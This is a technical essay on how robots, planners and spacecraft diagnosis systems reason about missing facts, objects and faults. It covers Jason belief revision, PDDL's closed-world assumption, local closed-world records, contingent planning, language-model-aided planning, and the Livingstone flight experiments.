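Suppose percepts have quality 3, the programmer's own beliefs 2 and messages 1. A porter sends the message moved(bed), and a plan combines it with the programmer's belief reliable(porter) to derive ~occupied(north). This conclusion has preference 1, the lower of 1 and 2. The camera then reports occupied(north), with preference 3. The algorithm removes ~occupied(north) and the weaker of its two supports, moved(bed), so that the plan cannot derive the conclusion again. The robot still believes reliable(porter).

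The time to remove a belief grows in proportion to kr + n, where k is the largest number of supports in any justification, r is the number of plans and n is the number of beliefs. With 5 supports, 200 plans and 1,000 beliefs, kr + n is 2,000, a small load for a robot's computer.

The designer must also choose what happens to conclusions that lose their support. Suppose ~occupied(north) is still in the belief base when the hospital finds that the porter's messages are unreliable. Under the "reason-maintenance" style, the robot drops ~occupied(north) along with reliable(porter) unless it has other grounds for believing that the north corridor is unoccupied. Under the "coherence" style, it keeps ~occupied(north) as long as nothing contradicts it. Reason maintenance is the safer choice for a belief that permits a robot to enter a corridor.

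By default the algorithm prefers percepts to messages, and newer information to older information of the same kind. *Plan-belief Revision in Jason*, by Jensen and Villadsen, gives the example of an agent hunting for treasure. The agent's sensors indicate treasure at location b, but another agent denies it. The agent trusts its sensors, which is easy to defend. It has also received conflicting messages about whether the treasure is at location a, and there is much less reason to prefer either message.

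Jensen and Villadsen also let the agent give up a plan instead of a belief. If the porter's message was true but a different bed is now in the corridor, the error lies in the plan, which inferred from one moved bed that the corridor was empty. Deleting the message would remove a true belief. Their algorithm again uses the ranking to choose between removing the plan and removing the belief, and they found no ordering that suits every case.

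I doubt that a safety-critical robot should always choose between two contradictory beliefs. Jason programmers can replace the preference rule, so a hospital could rank occupied(Corridor) above ~occupied(Corridor) whatever the source. It could also write a revision function that deletes both beliefs, which would leave the corridor's status unknown and send the robot to look. Neither change would have helped with the dead camera, because the robot's beliefs were consistent in that case.

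### Other languages and richer belief bases

The model checker Agent Java PathFinder can verify programs written in the agent language Gwendolen. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) explains that ~ means "does not believe" in Gwendolen. If a programmer copies ~occupied(C) from Jason, the test will therefore succeed when the agent doesn't know whether C is occupied, whereas in Jason it would fail. The manual's rescue robot represents explicit negatives with a separate predicate, no_rubble. It records no_rubble for a square when it reaches the square and does not believe there is rubble there. If its rubble detector were broken, it would record no_rubble for every square it visited.

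The manual also shows that a belief can be absent because the agent has not yet processed it. In one run the robot has lifted some rubble, but the belief that it is holding rubble is still in a queue, and the robot finds no applicable plan for its goal. Dennis's remedy is an action that does nothing, which gives the robot time to process the belief.

Marbel is a successor to GOAL, another agent language. *Programming Marbel Agents* (Hindriks, 2022) describes Marbel's rules as conditions that the agent evaluates as queries in Prolog, a logic programming language, against a single database. Prolog's "not" is negation as failure, so here too a programmer needs a separate predicate to record that something is false.

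A belief base written as an answer-set program can store the nurse's message that one of the two corridors is blocked, which Reiter's rule turned into a contradiction. Such a program can contain both kinds of negation, and a solver computes its consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. The nurse's message gives one answer set in which the north corridor is blocked and one in which the south corridor is. Adding "~blocked(south)" leaves only the first. Novák (2008), in *Cognitive agents with non-monotonic reasoning*, used an answer-set program as part of the belief base of Jazzbot, an agent that searches for and delivers objects in a 3D computer game. He left the problem of updates open, because the best methods then available had to store every change made during the agent's lifetime.

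Others have connected agents to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relations. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) surveys this work, including attempts to make the reasoning software interchangeable and a version of Jason that consults an ontology when it queries beliefs. The description logics behind most ontologies use the open-world assumption, so a missing fact starts out as unknown.

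*Epistemic Reasoning in Jason* (Vezina and Esfandiari, 2022) takes a more thorough approach by giving a Jason agent an explicit list of possible worlds. Each new belief removes the worlds that conflict with it. The agent knows a statement if it is true in every remaining world, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one. In the paper's example, an agent has a map of a five-by-five grid but does not know its own location. It perceives an obstacle below it and free squares on the other three sides, which leaves two possible locations. The shortest route to its target starts to the left from one and to the right from the other, so the agent can rule out moving up or down.

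They timed the method on the 50-by-50 map of a 2019 programming contest, where 2,500 possible locations give 2,500 worlds. Creating the worlds took 14 seconds, an update 75 milliseconds and a query 16 milliseconds. Agents in the contest had 4 seconds to choose each action, so an agent might miss the first three turns but would then keep up easily. A hospital could be harder, because independent facts multiply the number of worlds. Eleven corridors that may each be blocked give 2,048 worlds, and twenty give more than a million.

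The extension has other weaknesses. When the agent drops a belief, for example because it has moved and sees something new, the extension starts again from the original set of worlds, which can leave the agent less certain of its location than before the move. The extension also handles the nurse's message awkwardly, although possible worlds suit it well in principle. The extension builds each update by joining the agent's separate beliefs with "and", so a programmer would have to prepare for an "or" in advance.

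In all these systems, a proposition can be "unknown" only if somebody has named it. The condition "not wet(north) & not ~wet(north)" would succeed on the hospital robot today, but so would the same condition with any other word missing from its belief base. The robot tests only the conditions in its program. Vezina and Esfandiari acknowledge that a developer must anticipate every situation before the agent starts, because their extension cannot add worlds later. If an engineer fitted the robot with a grip sensor that reported wet(north), Jason would store the belief, but no plan would mention it, so the robot would drive down the wet corridor at its usual speed.

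## Planning when objects and facts are missing from the model

A Jason agent chooses among plans that a programmer wrote, whereas a planner builds its own from a planning domain. A gap in the domain can therefore spoil plans that nobody has read. Most planning domains follow STRIPS, a 1971 formalism that describes a state as a list of true facts, and an action as the facts it needs, adds and deletes. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee wrote for a 1998 planning competition, builds on STRIPS and became the usual input language for planners.

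### A correct plan that fails

Suppose the hospital robot also collects empty oxygen cylinders. Here is a shortened PDDL description, in which names with question marks are variables.

```
(:action drive
   :parameters   (?from ?to - place)
   :precondition (and (at ?from) (not (locked ?to)))
   :effect       (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))

(:action load
   :parameters   (?c - cylinder ?p - place)
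   :precondition (and (at ?p) (in ?c ?p))
   :effect       (and (aboard ?c) (not (in ?c ?p))))

(:objects  store ward_3 ward_4 - place   c1 c2 - cylinder)
(:init     (at store) (in c1 ward_3) (in c2 ward_4))
(:goal     (and (at store) (forall (?c - cylinder) (aboard ?c))))
```

A planner finds a five-step plan that is correct in the model: drive to ward 3, load c1, drive to ward 4, load c2, and drive back to the store.

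*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) applies the closed-world assumption to the initial facts unless the domain declares the :open-world requirement. Those facts do not include (locked ward_4), so the planner treats ward 4 as unlocked. If cleaners have locked it, the robot gets no further than the third step of its plan.

Suppose ward 4 is open, but a nurse has left another empty cylinder in ward 3. The planner turns "every cylinder" into c1 and c2, so the robot carries out all five steps and reports success while missing the third cylinder, just as it missed the overflow ward. This failure is the hardest to notice because no step goes wrong. The 1998 version of PDDL let a designer leave some objects undeclared if the initial facts made their type clear, but *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) required every problem to list all its objects. Soutchanski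 (2026), in *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models*, still describes domain closure as built into PDDL.

PDDL also assumes that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. The drive action's effects don't include locks, so if the store's door locks itself behind the robot, the store is still open in the model, and the robot comes back with its cylinders and cannot get in. Without this assumption, a designer would have to state that driving to ward 3 leaves ward 4 unlocked, leaves the cylinders where they were, and leaves nearly every other fact about the hospital unchanged.

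The :open-world flag would help only with the locked ward, because it applies to facts and not to objects or effects. It was never widely adopted. Bacchus left it out of the 2000 competition, and Planning.wiki, a PDDL reference site, says that a stronger flag, which includes :open-world, is rarely or never used.

### Recording where knowledge is complete

If a robot treats every unlisted fact as unknown, it can never conclude that it has collected all the cylinders, however many wards it searches. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) addressed this problem in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*. Their agent, a program that handled files by issuing UNIX commands, recorded where its knowledge was complete. They called such a record local closed-world information, or LCW.

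Suppose the agent runs the command "ls -a", which lists every file in a directory, on the directory /tex. It finds paper.tex and proofs.tex and stores two facts. It has also learned that /tex contains no other file, but it cannot store that as separate facts, because there are infinitely many possible file names. Instead it adds one formula to a second database:

LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

The formula means that the agent's facts include every file in /tex. Asked whether foo is in /tex, the agent first looks for a stored answer. Finding none, it checks whether an LCW formula covers the question. One does, so the answer is "false". For a directory the agent has never listed, the answer is "unknown".

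The agent must update these formulas when the world changes. Suppose it has also looked up the length of every file in /tex.

| Event | Is the list of files still complete? | Is the list of lengths still complete? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compresses paper.tex | Yes | No, because the new length is unknown |
| The agent moves new.tex into /tex | Yes, because it adds new.tex to its facts | Only if it knows or looks up the length of new.tex |
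| The agent moves proofs.tex out | Yes | Yes |
| The agent deletes every file in /tex | Yes, even if it had never listed them | Yes, because there are none |
| Another user adds a file unnoticed | No, but the agent still believes so | No, but the agent still believes so |

The last row violates the method's assumption that nothing changes without the agent's knowledge. Golden and colleagues mention that their working program relaxed this assumption by giving beliefs an expiry time, much like the age limit on the hospital's camera reports.

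They tested the program on 22 file-handling problems, of which 13 had a solution. With LCW it executed 55 steps and used 109 seconds of computing time. Without LCW it executed 724 steps and used 966 seconds, and it still ran out of time on eight problems. Much of the benefit came from the impossible problems, where an agent with LCW can establish that no suitable file exists and stop looking. The difference was smaller on another 14 problems, all solvable, which took 55 steps with LCW and 140 without. The bookkeeping takes little computing time. Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997) report about 2 milliseconds per inference in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*.

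"ls -a" gives complete information because the operating system itself maintains the list of files, but few robot sensors can guarantee completeness. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, describes a drone that assumes the only cars in view are those its software has identified. Although this assumption is local, it fails whenever the software misses a car. Similarly, a hospital robot that scans ward 3 and records that it knows of every cylinder in the ward is assuming that none are behind a curtain.

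### Planning for people not yet found

LCW lets an agent know when it has finished looking, but a planner also needs a reason to start looking. *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) describes a search-and-rescue robot that must reach the end of a corridor by a deadline. On the way, it learns that the rooms may contain injured people, whose locations it should report. Because its planner assumes a closed world and has no people on its list of objects, it has no reason to look for anyone to report.

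They added a construct called an open-world quantified goal. It has five parts, shown here in simplified notation:

```
for each    zone Z
look for    a human H
until       looked_for(H, Z)
suppose     injured(H), in(H, Z)
goal        reported(H, Z)        optional, worth 100
```

When the robot detects a doorway, the system adds a room to the model, along with an imaginary injured person inside it. The planner can stay closed-world because it now has a victim in the model and an unmet goal. It drops the goal if the cost of going in exceeds the goal's reward of 100 units. Otherwise, the robot follows the plan only until it has looked around the room. At that point, looked_for is true and the system deletes the imaginary person. If the robot has found a real injured person, the planner makes a new plan to report them.

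Talamadupula and colleagues ran a real robot past three rooms 16 times, once for each combination of four settings. A green box in one room stood for an injured person, and a blue box in another stood for a healthy one. In four runs, reporting was optional and carried no reward, and the robot drove past every room. In the other twelve, it entered the first room and reported the green box. It then searched the other two rooms in six of these runs, all with the longer deadline. Four others combined compulsory reporting with the shorter deadline, and in these no plan could meet all the goals after the first room. The robot never reported the blue box.

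These runs are good evidence that the planner weighs rewards and deadlines sensibly, but they show little about how well the robot would find people, who are harder to recognise than coloured boxes. The robot also treats a room as searched after a single look, so it would miss someone lying behind a desk. A designer must also specify in advance what to look for, so the system will not hypothesise a gas leak and investigate it unless someone has included gas leaks as a possibility.

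### Looking first, or preparing for every case

Sometimes the designer can list the possibilities, but the agent doesn't know which one is true. A contingent (or conditional) planner then produces a plan that includes sensing and branches on the results. A conformant planner produces a fixed sequence of actions that achieves the goal from every possible initial situation, as defined in *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*.

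Suppose a robot has to load a cylinder that is in either ward 3 or ward 4, and the load command has no effect where there is no cylinder. With a conformant plan, the robot visits both wards and executes the command in each, so it needs no sensor but always makes two visits. With a contingent plan, it looks in ward 3 and goes on to ward 4 only if the cylinder isn't there, which averages one and a half visits if the wards are equally likely. Some problems have no conformant solution. For example, if a medicine is for whichever of two patients has high blood sugar, the robot has to find out which patient that is.

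Both methods can require a great deal of computation. If each of ten doors may be locked, there are 1,024 possible initial states, and a contingent plan that checks every door can have 1,024 branches. A conformant planner works with sets of states that are still possible, of which there are 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Rintanen (2004) proved in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* that deciding whether there is a contingent plan that is certain to succeed is 2-EXP-complete, which means that in the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size. Without any observation, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, so the memory needed can grow exponentially. Sensing can therefore make planning harder even when it saves the robot a journey.

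Practical problems are often easier than this. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2009) translates a conformant problem into an ordinary planning problem. The translation grows exponentially only with the problem's "width", roughly the number of uncertainties that jointly affect one condition, and for most benchmarks the width is bounded. For example, planning around ten doors whose state is unknown is much easier when each door affects a separate errand than when all ten affect one delivery.

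The usual way to keep a contingent plan manageable is to leave its tree of branches unfinished. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes a method that plans during execution, because a tree that covers every future observation can be prohibitively large. Talamadupula and colleagues also chose replanning, since their robot would otherwise have needed a branch for every possible door and room. But the robot then starts to act before anyone knows that it can finish. This hardly matters if it can turn round and try another corridor. Where a mistake is irreversible, the full tree may be worth building, because the planner can discover before the first step that no safe plan exists.

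Conformant planners usually share PDDL's assumption that all objects are named in advance, as *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* (2025) points out. Soutchanski's planner does not make this assumption, and it treats unstated facts as unknown. In his example, a tray holds a slice of pizza that spans 100 degrees. The planner can cut the slice in half and serve Bob and Sue 50 degrees each, however many other people and trays exist. It accepts an action only if the action is possible in every world consistent with the known facts, so it finds no plan if those facts include no slice. It also needs an upper limit on the length of the plan, which keeps the number of unnamed objects it must consider finite.

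### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest things that the robot's designers never listed. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (Ding et al., 2022) describes COWP, a system that pairs a classical planner with a language model that supplies common sense about the task. Suppose a robot has to serve water and the only cup is broken. The classical planner has no solution, but if the language model suggests a glass, the system can add to the planning domain that a glass can replace the cup, then plan again. The classical planner still works out the sequence of actions, so a suggestion is useful only if the robot has the skills to carry it out.

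COWP's developers collected 561 situations in which something goes wrong while a robot performs a dining task, and COWP handled them better than earlier planners for both closed and open worlds. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) reports the same result on 1,085 situations. All of these situations concern dining, which is well covered in language models' training data, so the result may not carry over to less familiar subjects such as oxygen cylinders. Both papers also call for better perception, since a robot that doesn't detect a broken cup won't query the language model about it.

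Later systems give the language model narrower roles. According to *Tru-POMDP* (2025), systems that combine language models with explicit planners generally assume the robot can observe everything. *Tru-POMDP* instead plans over a tree of hypotheses about the hidden state of the world and what the person wants. *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026) adds a "find" action to the planning domain. The planner treats "find" as certain to succeed, so it can schedule a search between other tasks, while a learned component guides the search. An earlier method had to locate every object before it could start the task. *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) also uses a language model to inform the search and leaves the planning to an explicit model.

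In *OntoPlan* (2026), language-model agents interpret the instruction, ask for clarification and state the task formally, and a PDDL planner then produces the plan from a shared model of the world. The stated reason for this division is that action sequences that come directly from a language model often violate preconditions or safety constraints. This should make violations rarer, but the planner can check only the preconditions it has. If the language model omits the requirement that cylinders travel upright, the closed-world assumption allows the planner to lay them flat.

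A language model in this role also has to follow the right closure rule. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this by giving models the same facts, rule and question under different instructions. In one item about cloud computing, a fact that the rule needs is missing. The right answer is "unknown" if the instructions leave all predicates open, and would be "false" if they closed them all. Another version's instructions list the predicates for which the facts are complete, the kind of information that Golden and colleagues' agent kept in its second database.

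### Which method fits which gap

| What is missing | Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a named fact is true, when mistakes are reversible | Sense and replan | A sensor for that fact |
| The same, when a mistake is irreversible | Full contingent plan | Few enough branches to compute |
| The same, with no sensor | Conformant plan | One sequence that works in every case |
| Whether a list of objects is complete | Local closed-world record | A truly exhaustive look, and no unnoticed changes |
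| Objects of a known kind, not yet found | Open-world quantified goal | A designer who names the kind and its value |
| The location of a known object | "Find" action | A search that usually succeeds |
| A substitute or precondition nobody listed | Language model with a planner | A robot that notices the problem, and a sound suggestion |

An effect that nobody listed, such as the store's door locking itself, is harder to plan for. A language model might predict it if someone thought to ask about doors. Otherwise the robot finds out when a step fails. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) starts from such a failure. A simulated robot has to switch on a light at the end of a row of cells, but its planner's model does not include doors. When a move does not have the predicted effect, the robot detects that it is stuck and learns by trial and error to open the door. It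 can also choose to hand control back to the planner, so it only has to learn how to get past the door, and it can use the same routine at the next one. The paper leaves unsafe actions out of scope, but a hospital could not ignore them, because there may be a patient on the other side of the door.

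## Diagnosing spacecraft faults that nobody listed

When a step of a plan fails, an agent needs to know what has broken before it can plan around the damage. A hospital robot can call a technician, but a space probe may have to find the fault itself. In *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, Williams and Nayak (1996) argued that a probe could meet far too many different failures over its lifetime for engineers to write a response to each before launch. They wanted the probe to work out both the fault and the remedy from a model of its parts.

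### From a list of faults to an unknown mode

The first diagnostic programs used rules that linked symptoms directly to faults, such as "if the lamp is dark, the bulb has burnt out". *Assumptions in Model-based Diagnosis* points out that such programs could diagnose only symptoms their designers had foreseen. They also relied on a closed-world assumption about faults, since they could never identify a fault that was missing from the rules.

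A program can instead use a model of how each part behaves when it works. It predicts what the sensors should read, and if a reading differs, it looks for parts whose failure would remove the contradiction. The General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) of 1987 worked this way. It needed no list of faults, because it assumed nothing about how a broken part behaves. But it also accepted absurd faults, rating a bulb that shines while disconnected as likely as one that has burnt out.

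Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, who had built GDE, combined the two approaches in 1989 in a program called Sherlock. It gives every component a set of possible modes, each with a probability. One mode is correct operation, others are known faults, and the last is an unknown mode, which has no predicted behavior and so covers every unlisted fault.

De Kleer and Williams illustrated this with three inverters in a row, A, B and C. An inverter is a logic gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose each has a 0.99 probability of being good, 0.008 of being stuck at 1 (it outputs 1 whatever its input), 0.001 of being stuck at 0, and 0.001 of being in the unknown mode. An engineer feeds in a 0. Working inverters would output 1, 0 and 1 in turn, but the final output is 0.

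If only one inverter is faulty, six explanations remain. Each explanation's weight is its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed output. The stuck-at faults in the table below predict the output with certainty. An inverter in the unknown mode could output either value, so the observed 0 has a probability of one half. (The other two inverters are good in every row, which adds the same factor throughout and cancels out.)

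| Fault | Weight | After the output of 0 | After a reading of 0 between B and C | After the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 8.7% | 0 | 0 |
| B stuck at 1 | 0.008 | 69.6% | 0 | 0 |
| C stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 8.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| A unknown | 0.0005 | 4.3% | 0 | 0 |
| B unknown | 0.0005 | 4.3% | 0 | 0 |
| C unknown | 0.0005 | 4.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The best guess is that B is stuck at 1, with a probability of about 70 percent. The engineer then measures the wire between B and C and reads 0. Inverter C is receiving a 0 and sending out a 0, which a working inverter never does. If there is only one fault, A and B must be working.

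For a second test the engineer feeds in a 1, so A should output 0, B should output 1 and C should output 0. But the final output is 1, which means C cannot be stuck at 0, and only its unknown mode is left. A program with a closed list of faults would have no diagnosis, even if it allowed all three inverters to be broken at once, because the first test rules out every listed mode of C except stuck at 0 and the second rules out that one. In fact C is passing its input through unchanged, as it might if a blob of solder joined its two terminals.

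### Finding a fault without explaining it

The drawback of an unknown mode is that it fits any observation, so a program that includes one can never prove that a component is working. *"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine* (Struss and Dressler, 1989) describes a rival program that adds fault models to GDE to make such proofs possible. It concludes that a component is working if none of the component's possible faults fits the observations. Suppose an inverter turns 0 into 1 and then 1 into 0. It cannot be stuck at either value, so a program that lists only the two stuck-at faults concludes that it is good. With the probabilities above, a program with an unknown mode still assigns a probability of about 1 in 4,000 to the inverter being faulty in some other way.

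A program that can never clear a component may keep many unlikely suspects, which is a real problem in a machine with thousands of parts. However, a proof that a component works depends on the list of faults being complete. An inverter that works when cool and fails when hot would pass both tests, and the program would wrongly declare it good.

The unknown mode also suggests no repair. An engineer can replace inverter C without knowing what is wrong with it, but a spacecraft has to keep using its damaged parts or work around them. Collins (1993), in *Process-Based Diagnosis*, therefore argued that a diagnosis should explain a fault as well as locate it. In his example, a technician notices that the level in a vat of sulphuric acid is falling although every valve registers as closed. The technician rules out boiling because the acid vapour would have been fatal. A valve could be open only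 if the valve, its position indicator and the flow meter on its pipe had all failed separately. The technician concludes that the vat is leaking, and finds a pool underneath it.

A plant model that lists every pipe still leaves out leaks. Collins's program treats "these are all the flows out of the vat" as an explicit closed-world assumption, which it can drop when the readings contradict it. It then searches its general knowledge of fluids for a process that would lower the level in the vat. It needs no special fault model for leaks, because a leak is an ordinary flow along a path missing from the plant model. Collins assumed that this general knowledge was correct, so the program can discover new arrangements of familiar processes, but it could not explain a falling level by a chemical reaction if its theory covered only flow and boiling.

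### How Livingstone identifies and works around faults

Williams and Nayak's program for spacecraft, Livingstone, describes each component by a small set of modes and the transitions between them. A driver that operates a valve, for instance, may be on, off, resettable or failed. At each step, a component makes either its normal transition or a failure transition, and each transition has a probability.

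The first half of Livingstone's work is mode identification. It starts from its last estimate of each component's mode, adds the latest commands, and searches for the most probable transitions that agree with the new sensor readings. A set of transitions that contradicts a reading gets a probability of zero. Livingstone then finds which part of the set caused the contradiction and skips every other candidate containing that part. Williams and Nayak tested it on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components and an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10^43 combinations. In seven failure scenarios, it checked 4 to 16 candidates and took at most 5.5 seconds.

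Mode reconfiguration then looks for the commands that use up the fewest resources and, according to the model, will achieve the current goal from every state that Livingstone has not ruled out. The Saturn probe Cassini had two main engines. Some of its fuel valves could open and close repeatedly, while others, the pyro valves, worked by a small explosive charge and could change state only once. If the left engine overheats, the best remedy is to fire only the two pyro valves that lead to the right engine and open the ordinary valves on that side.

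Williams and Nayak required component models to express unmodelled failures. When they tested mode identification on standard logic circuits, they gave each gate an unknown mode, with a probability of 0.002, compared with 0.099 for the stuck-at modes. By definition, a valve in an unknown mode may do anything in response to a command, so no command that relies on the valve is sure to achieve the goal. Livingstone therefore depends on spare hardware to survive unlisted faults. It can switch to the right engine if the left one has failed in an unlisted way, but it would have no remedy on a probe with only one engine.

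### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave control of the probe Deep Space 1 to a program called Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how the program combined Livingstone with a planner and an executive, which carries out plans. Controllers on Earth supplied goals instead of detailed commands. The team prepared four simulated faults that Remote Agent could not tell from real ones: a camera switch stuck on, a failed sensor, a communication failure on the data bus and a thruster valve stuck closed.

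The first run began on Monday 17 May. A radio signal took more than 13 minutes to reach the probe and return (Rayman 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). When Remote Agent could not switch the camera off, it tried several more times, then made a new plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use. It photographed its target asteroids and started the ion engine.

About 20 hours into the run, Remote Agent failed to switch the engine off on schedule. Its executive had deadlocked because two threads, parts of the program that run side by side, were each waiting for the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard that keeps threads from interfering with each other, so the outcome depended on which thread went first. This situation had arisen thousands of times on the ground, and the wrong thread had never gone first.

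Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock because it modeled the spacecraft but not the executive running alongside it. People on the ground found the cause by sending commands that made the program report its state. Rayman adds that Remote Agent had issued a backup shutdown command when it started the engine, and that this command shut the engine down. The backup required no diagnosis, so it worked even though nobody had foreseen the failure.

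The team soon had a correction ready, but the mission's managers refused to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. On Friday they let the uncorrected program run for another six hours because they judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in that time. During this run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence, but the failure was outside its scope, and its record of the spacecraft's state was no longer accurate. The error happened to do no harm, and Remote Agent completed all the experiment's formal objectives.

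The flight is good evidence that Livingstone could handle faults included in its model on a real spacecraft's computer, but weak evidence about unlisted faults, because the two real failures during the runs were in software that the model did not cover. Ground testing had similar gaps. Nayak and colleagues report that the planner's testers had assumed the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. This was one reason their tests missed cases in which the planner ran out of time.

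### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

Five years later, NASA tried a successor, Livingstone 2, on a satellite that photographs the Earth. The new version could keep several possible histories of the satellite and revise them as readings came in. In *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, Hayden, Sweet and colleagues describe Livingstone 2's model of two imaging instruments and a data recorder. Components in the model could have an "unknownFault" mode, which covered any fault that the model did not list.

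The team tested Livingstone 2 by altering the readings it received. In one test, the satellite commanded an instrument's cover to open, but a sensor never reported that the cover was fully open. The program produced two explanations, that the sensor had failed or that the cover had stuck partway. Later the satellite commanded the cover to close, and a different sensor reported that it was fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so the program dropped that explanation and kept the sensor fault. In another test, the data recorder failed to record, and the program diagnosed an unknown fault in the recorder's software. An operator would know where to look but would still have to find the cause.

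Livingstone 2 passed 16 of its 17 test scenarios, 15 of which contained a fault. The one it failed involved a switch called a data gate. Hayden and colleagues explain that in ground tests, the satellite sent a command to enable the gate and then one to disable it before any reading could confirm the first. The program received a reading of "disabled", as it expected, and did not detect that the gate had never been enabled. It assumes that nothing has failed until it receives evidence to the contrary, which is a closed-world assumption about faults.

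Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that the program then ran for at least 143 days in total. No component within its scope failed during that time, and the only faults it reported were two false alarms. The first came when the satellite began taking images before it had finished sending data to the ground. Livingstone 2 detected that the recorder had changed state but had not received the command responsible, so it diagnosed a fault. The second came when the satellite's processor was so overloaded that the program received data about a command's effect before it received the command. (The paper's conclusion describes the longest run, of 55 days, as free of false alarms, but the paper's account of that run includes this one.) Both times, the program had not received the command when it made its diagnosis, so it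 reasoned as if none had been given.

One of the long runs ended when a file disappeared while the satellite's planning software was processing it, halting the software. Like the deadlock on Deep Space 1, this was a real failure in a program that the diagnostic model left out. The model also omitted the satellite's power supply, its attitude control and a cooler, because these vary continuously and Livingstone 2 could represent only discrete states.

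### Why missions did not adopt it

Kurien and R-Moreno, who had worked on both flight experiments, reported in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010) that no spacecraft project had gone on to use Livingstone in operations. They also knew of none that had adopted any other form of model-based diagnosis. Their explanation was economic. For a mission that had already flown, they estimated the most that a perfect onboard system could have contributed. To find the expected value of a real system, they then worked out which events would all have to occur before it was of any use. After applying this method to the Mars Exploration Rover mission, they concluded that their own earlier expectations had rested on mistaken assumptions.

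The expected benefit of onboard diagnosis can be small because several conditions must all hold. In a hypothetical example, a mission has a 50 percent chance of a serious fault, the model covers half of such faults, and the spacecraft has spare hardware for half of those. Waiting for controllers on Earth would do lasting harm in only one case in five. The chance that onboard diagnosis helps is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5 percent. About one mission in 40 would benefit, although the model would have to be built and tested for all 40. Adding unknown modes could increase the share of faults that the model covers, but would not change the other three factors.

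Livingstone also had to offer more than the simpler rules already on Earth Observing One, which compared individual readings with fixed limits. If the battery's charge fell too low, for example, the satellite switched off equipment and went into a safe state. Hayden and colleagues point out that such rules do not identify the cause of a problem. A single power failure can set off many alarms at once, whereas Livingstone 2 can trace a cover that will not move to a failed power supply.

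For unlisted faults, though, it helps that the rule doesn't depend on the cause. A low battery triggers the same response whether the cause is a known fault or one that nobody thought of, and people can then diagnose it from the ground. The case for onboard diagnosis is stronger when a spacecraft has no time to stop and wait. Williams and Nayak's simulated probe had one hour to enter orbit around Saturn, and Livingstone got it there despite at least half a dozen failures, including some unplanned bugs in the simulator.

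### When every part passes its test

An unknown mode covers any fault within a component, but some failures occur even though every component meets its specification. In *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, Kuhn and de Kleer call these interaction faults. Their example is a circuit with two AND gates followed by an inverter. With every input set to 1, both gates should output 1 and the inverter should output 0, but the circuit outputs 1.

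A technician tests the parts separately. Gates A and B each output 1 when they should, and the inverter turns 1 into 0. The fault may occur because two of the parts are slow. Each delay is within its specification, but together they make the signal arrive too late.

Standard diagnosis cannot explain this fault. If the three separate results always hold, the whole circuit must output 0, but it output 1. The observations contradict each other whatever modes the program assigns to the parts, so adding an unknown mode to each part does not help. Standard diagnosis relies on the mistaken assumption that parts affect each other only through the connections in the model.

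Kuhn and de Kleer address this by letting groups of components be faulty as well as single ones. A group can be faulty only if all its members, and all smaller groups within it, are healthy. A faulty group can explain only observations that involve all of its members. After the four tests, their method gives three minimal diagnoses: an interaction between A and B, between A and C, or between B and C, so the technician knows to test the parts in pairs.

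The number of groups grows quickly with the number of components. Three components form four groups of two or more, while the 80 components of the spacecraft that Williams and Nayak simulated form 3,160 pairs and about 10^24 groups of all sizes. Kuhn and de Kleer therefore add a group to the model only when it is needed for the diagnosis. Like an unknown mode, a faulty group shows where the fault is but doesn't explain it.

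Hayden and colleagues give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as a real example. An unfolding leg most likely caused a brief spike in the signal from a touch sensor. The software treated the spike as a landing and shut off the engine about 40 metres above the ground. They argue that a model covering both altitude and landing gear would have revealed the error, because a lander cannot be high above the surface and standing on it. This constraint does not depend on legs or spikes, so it could expose a false landing signal whatever the cause.

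The argument benefits from hindsight, since someone would have had to put altitude and touchdown in the same model. But the mission's engineers had foreseen false signals. They had written a requirement to ignore the sensor until the lander was below 40 metres, and the software's specification left it out. Implementing that requirement would have saved the lander, and better diagnosis might have too.

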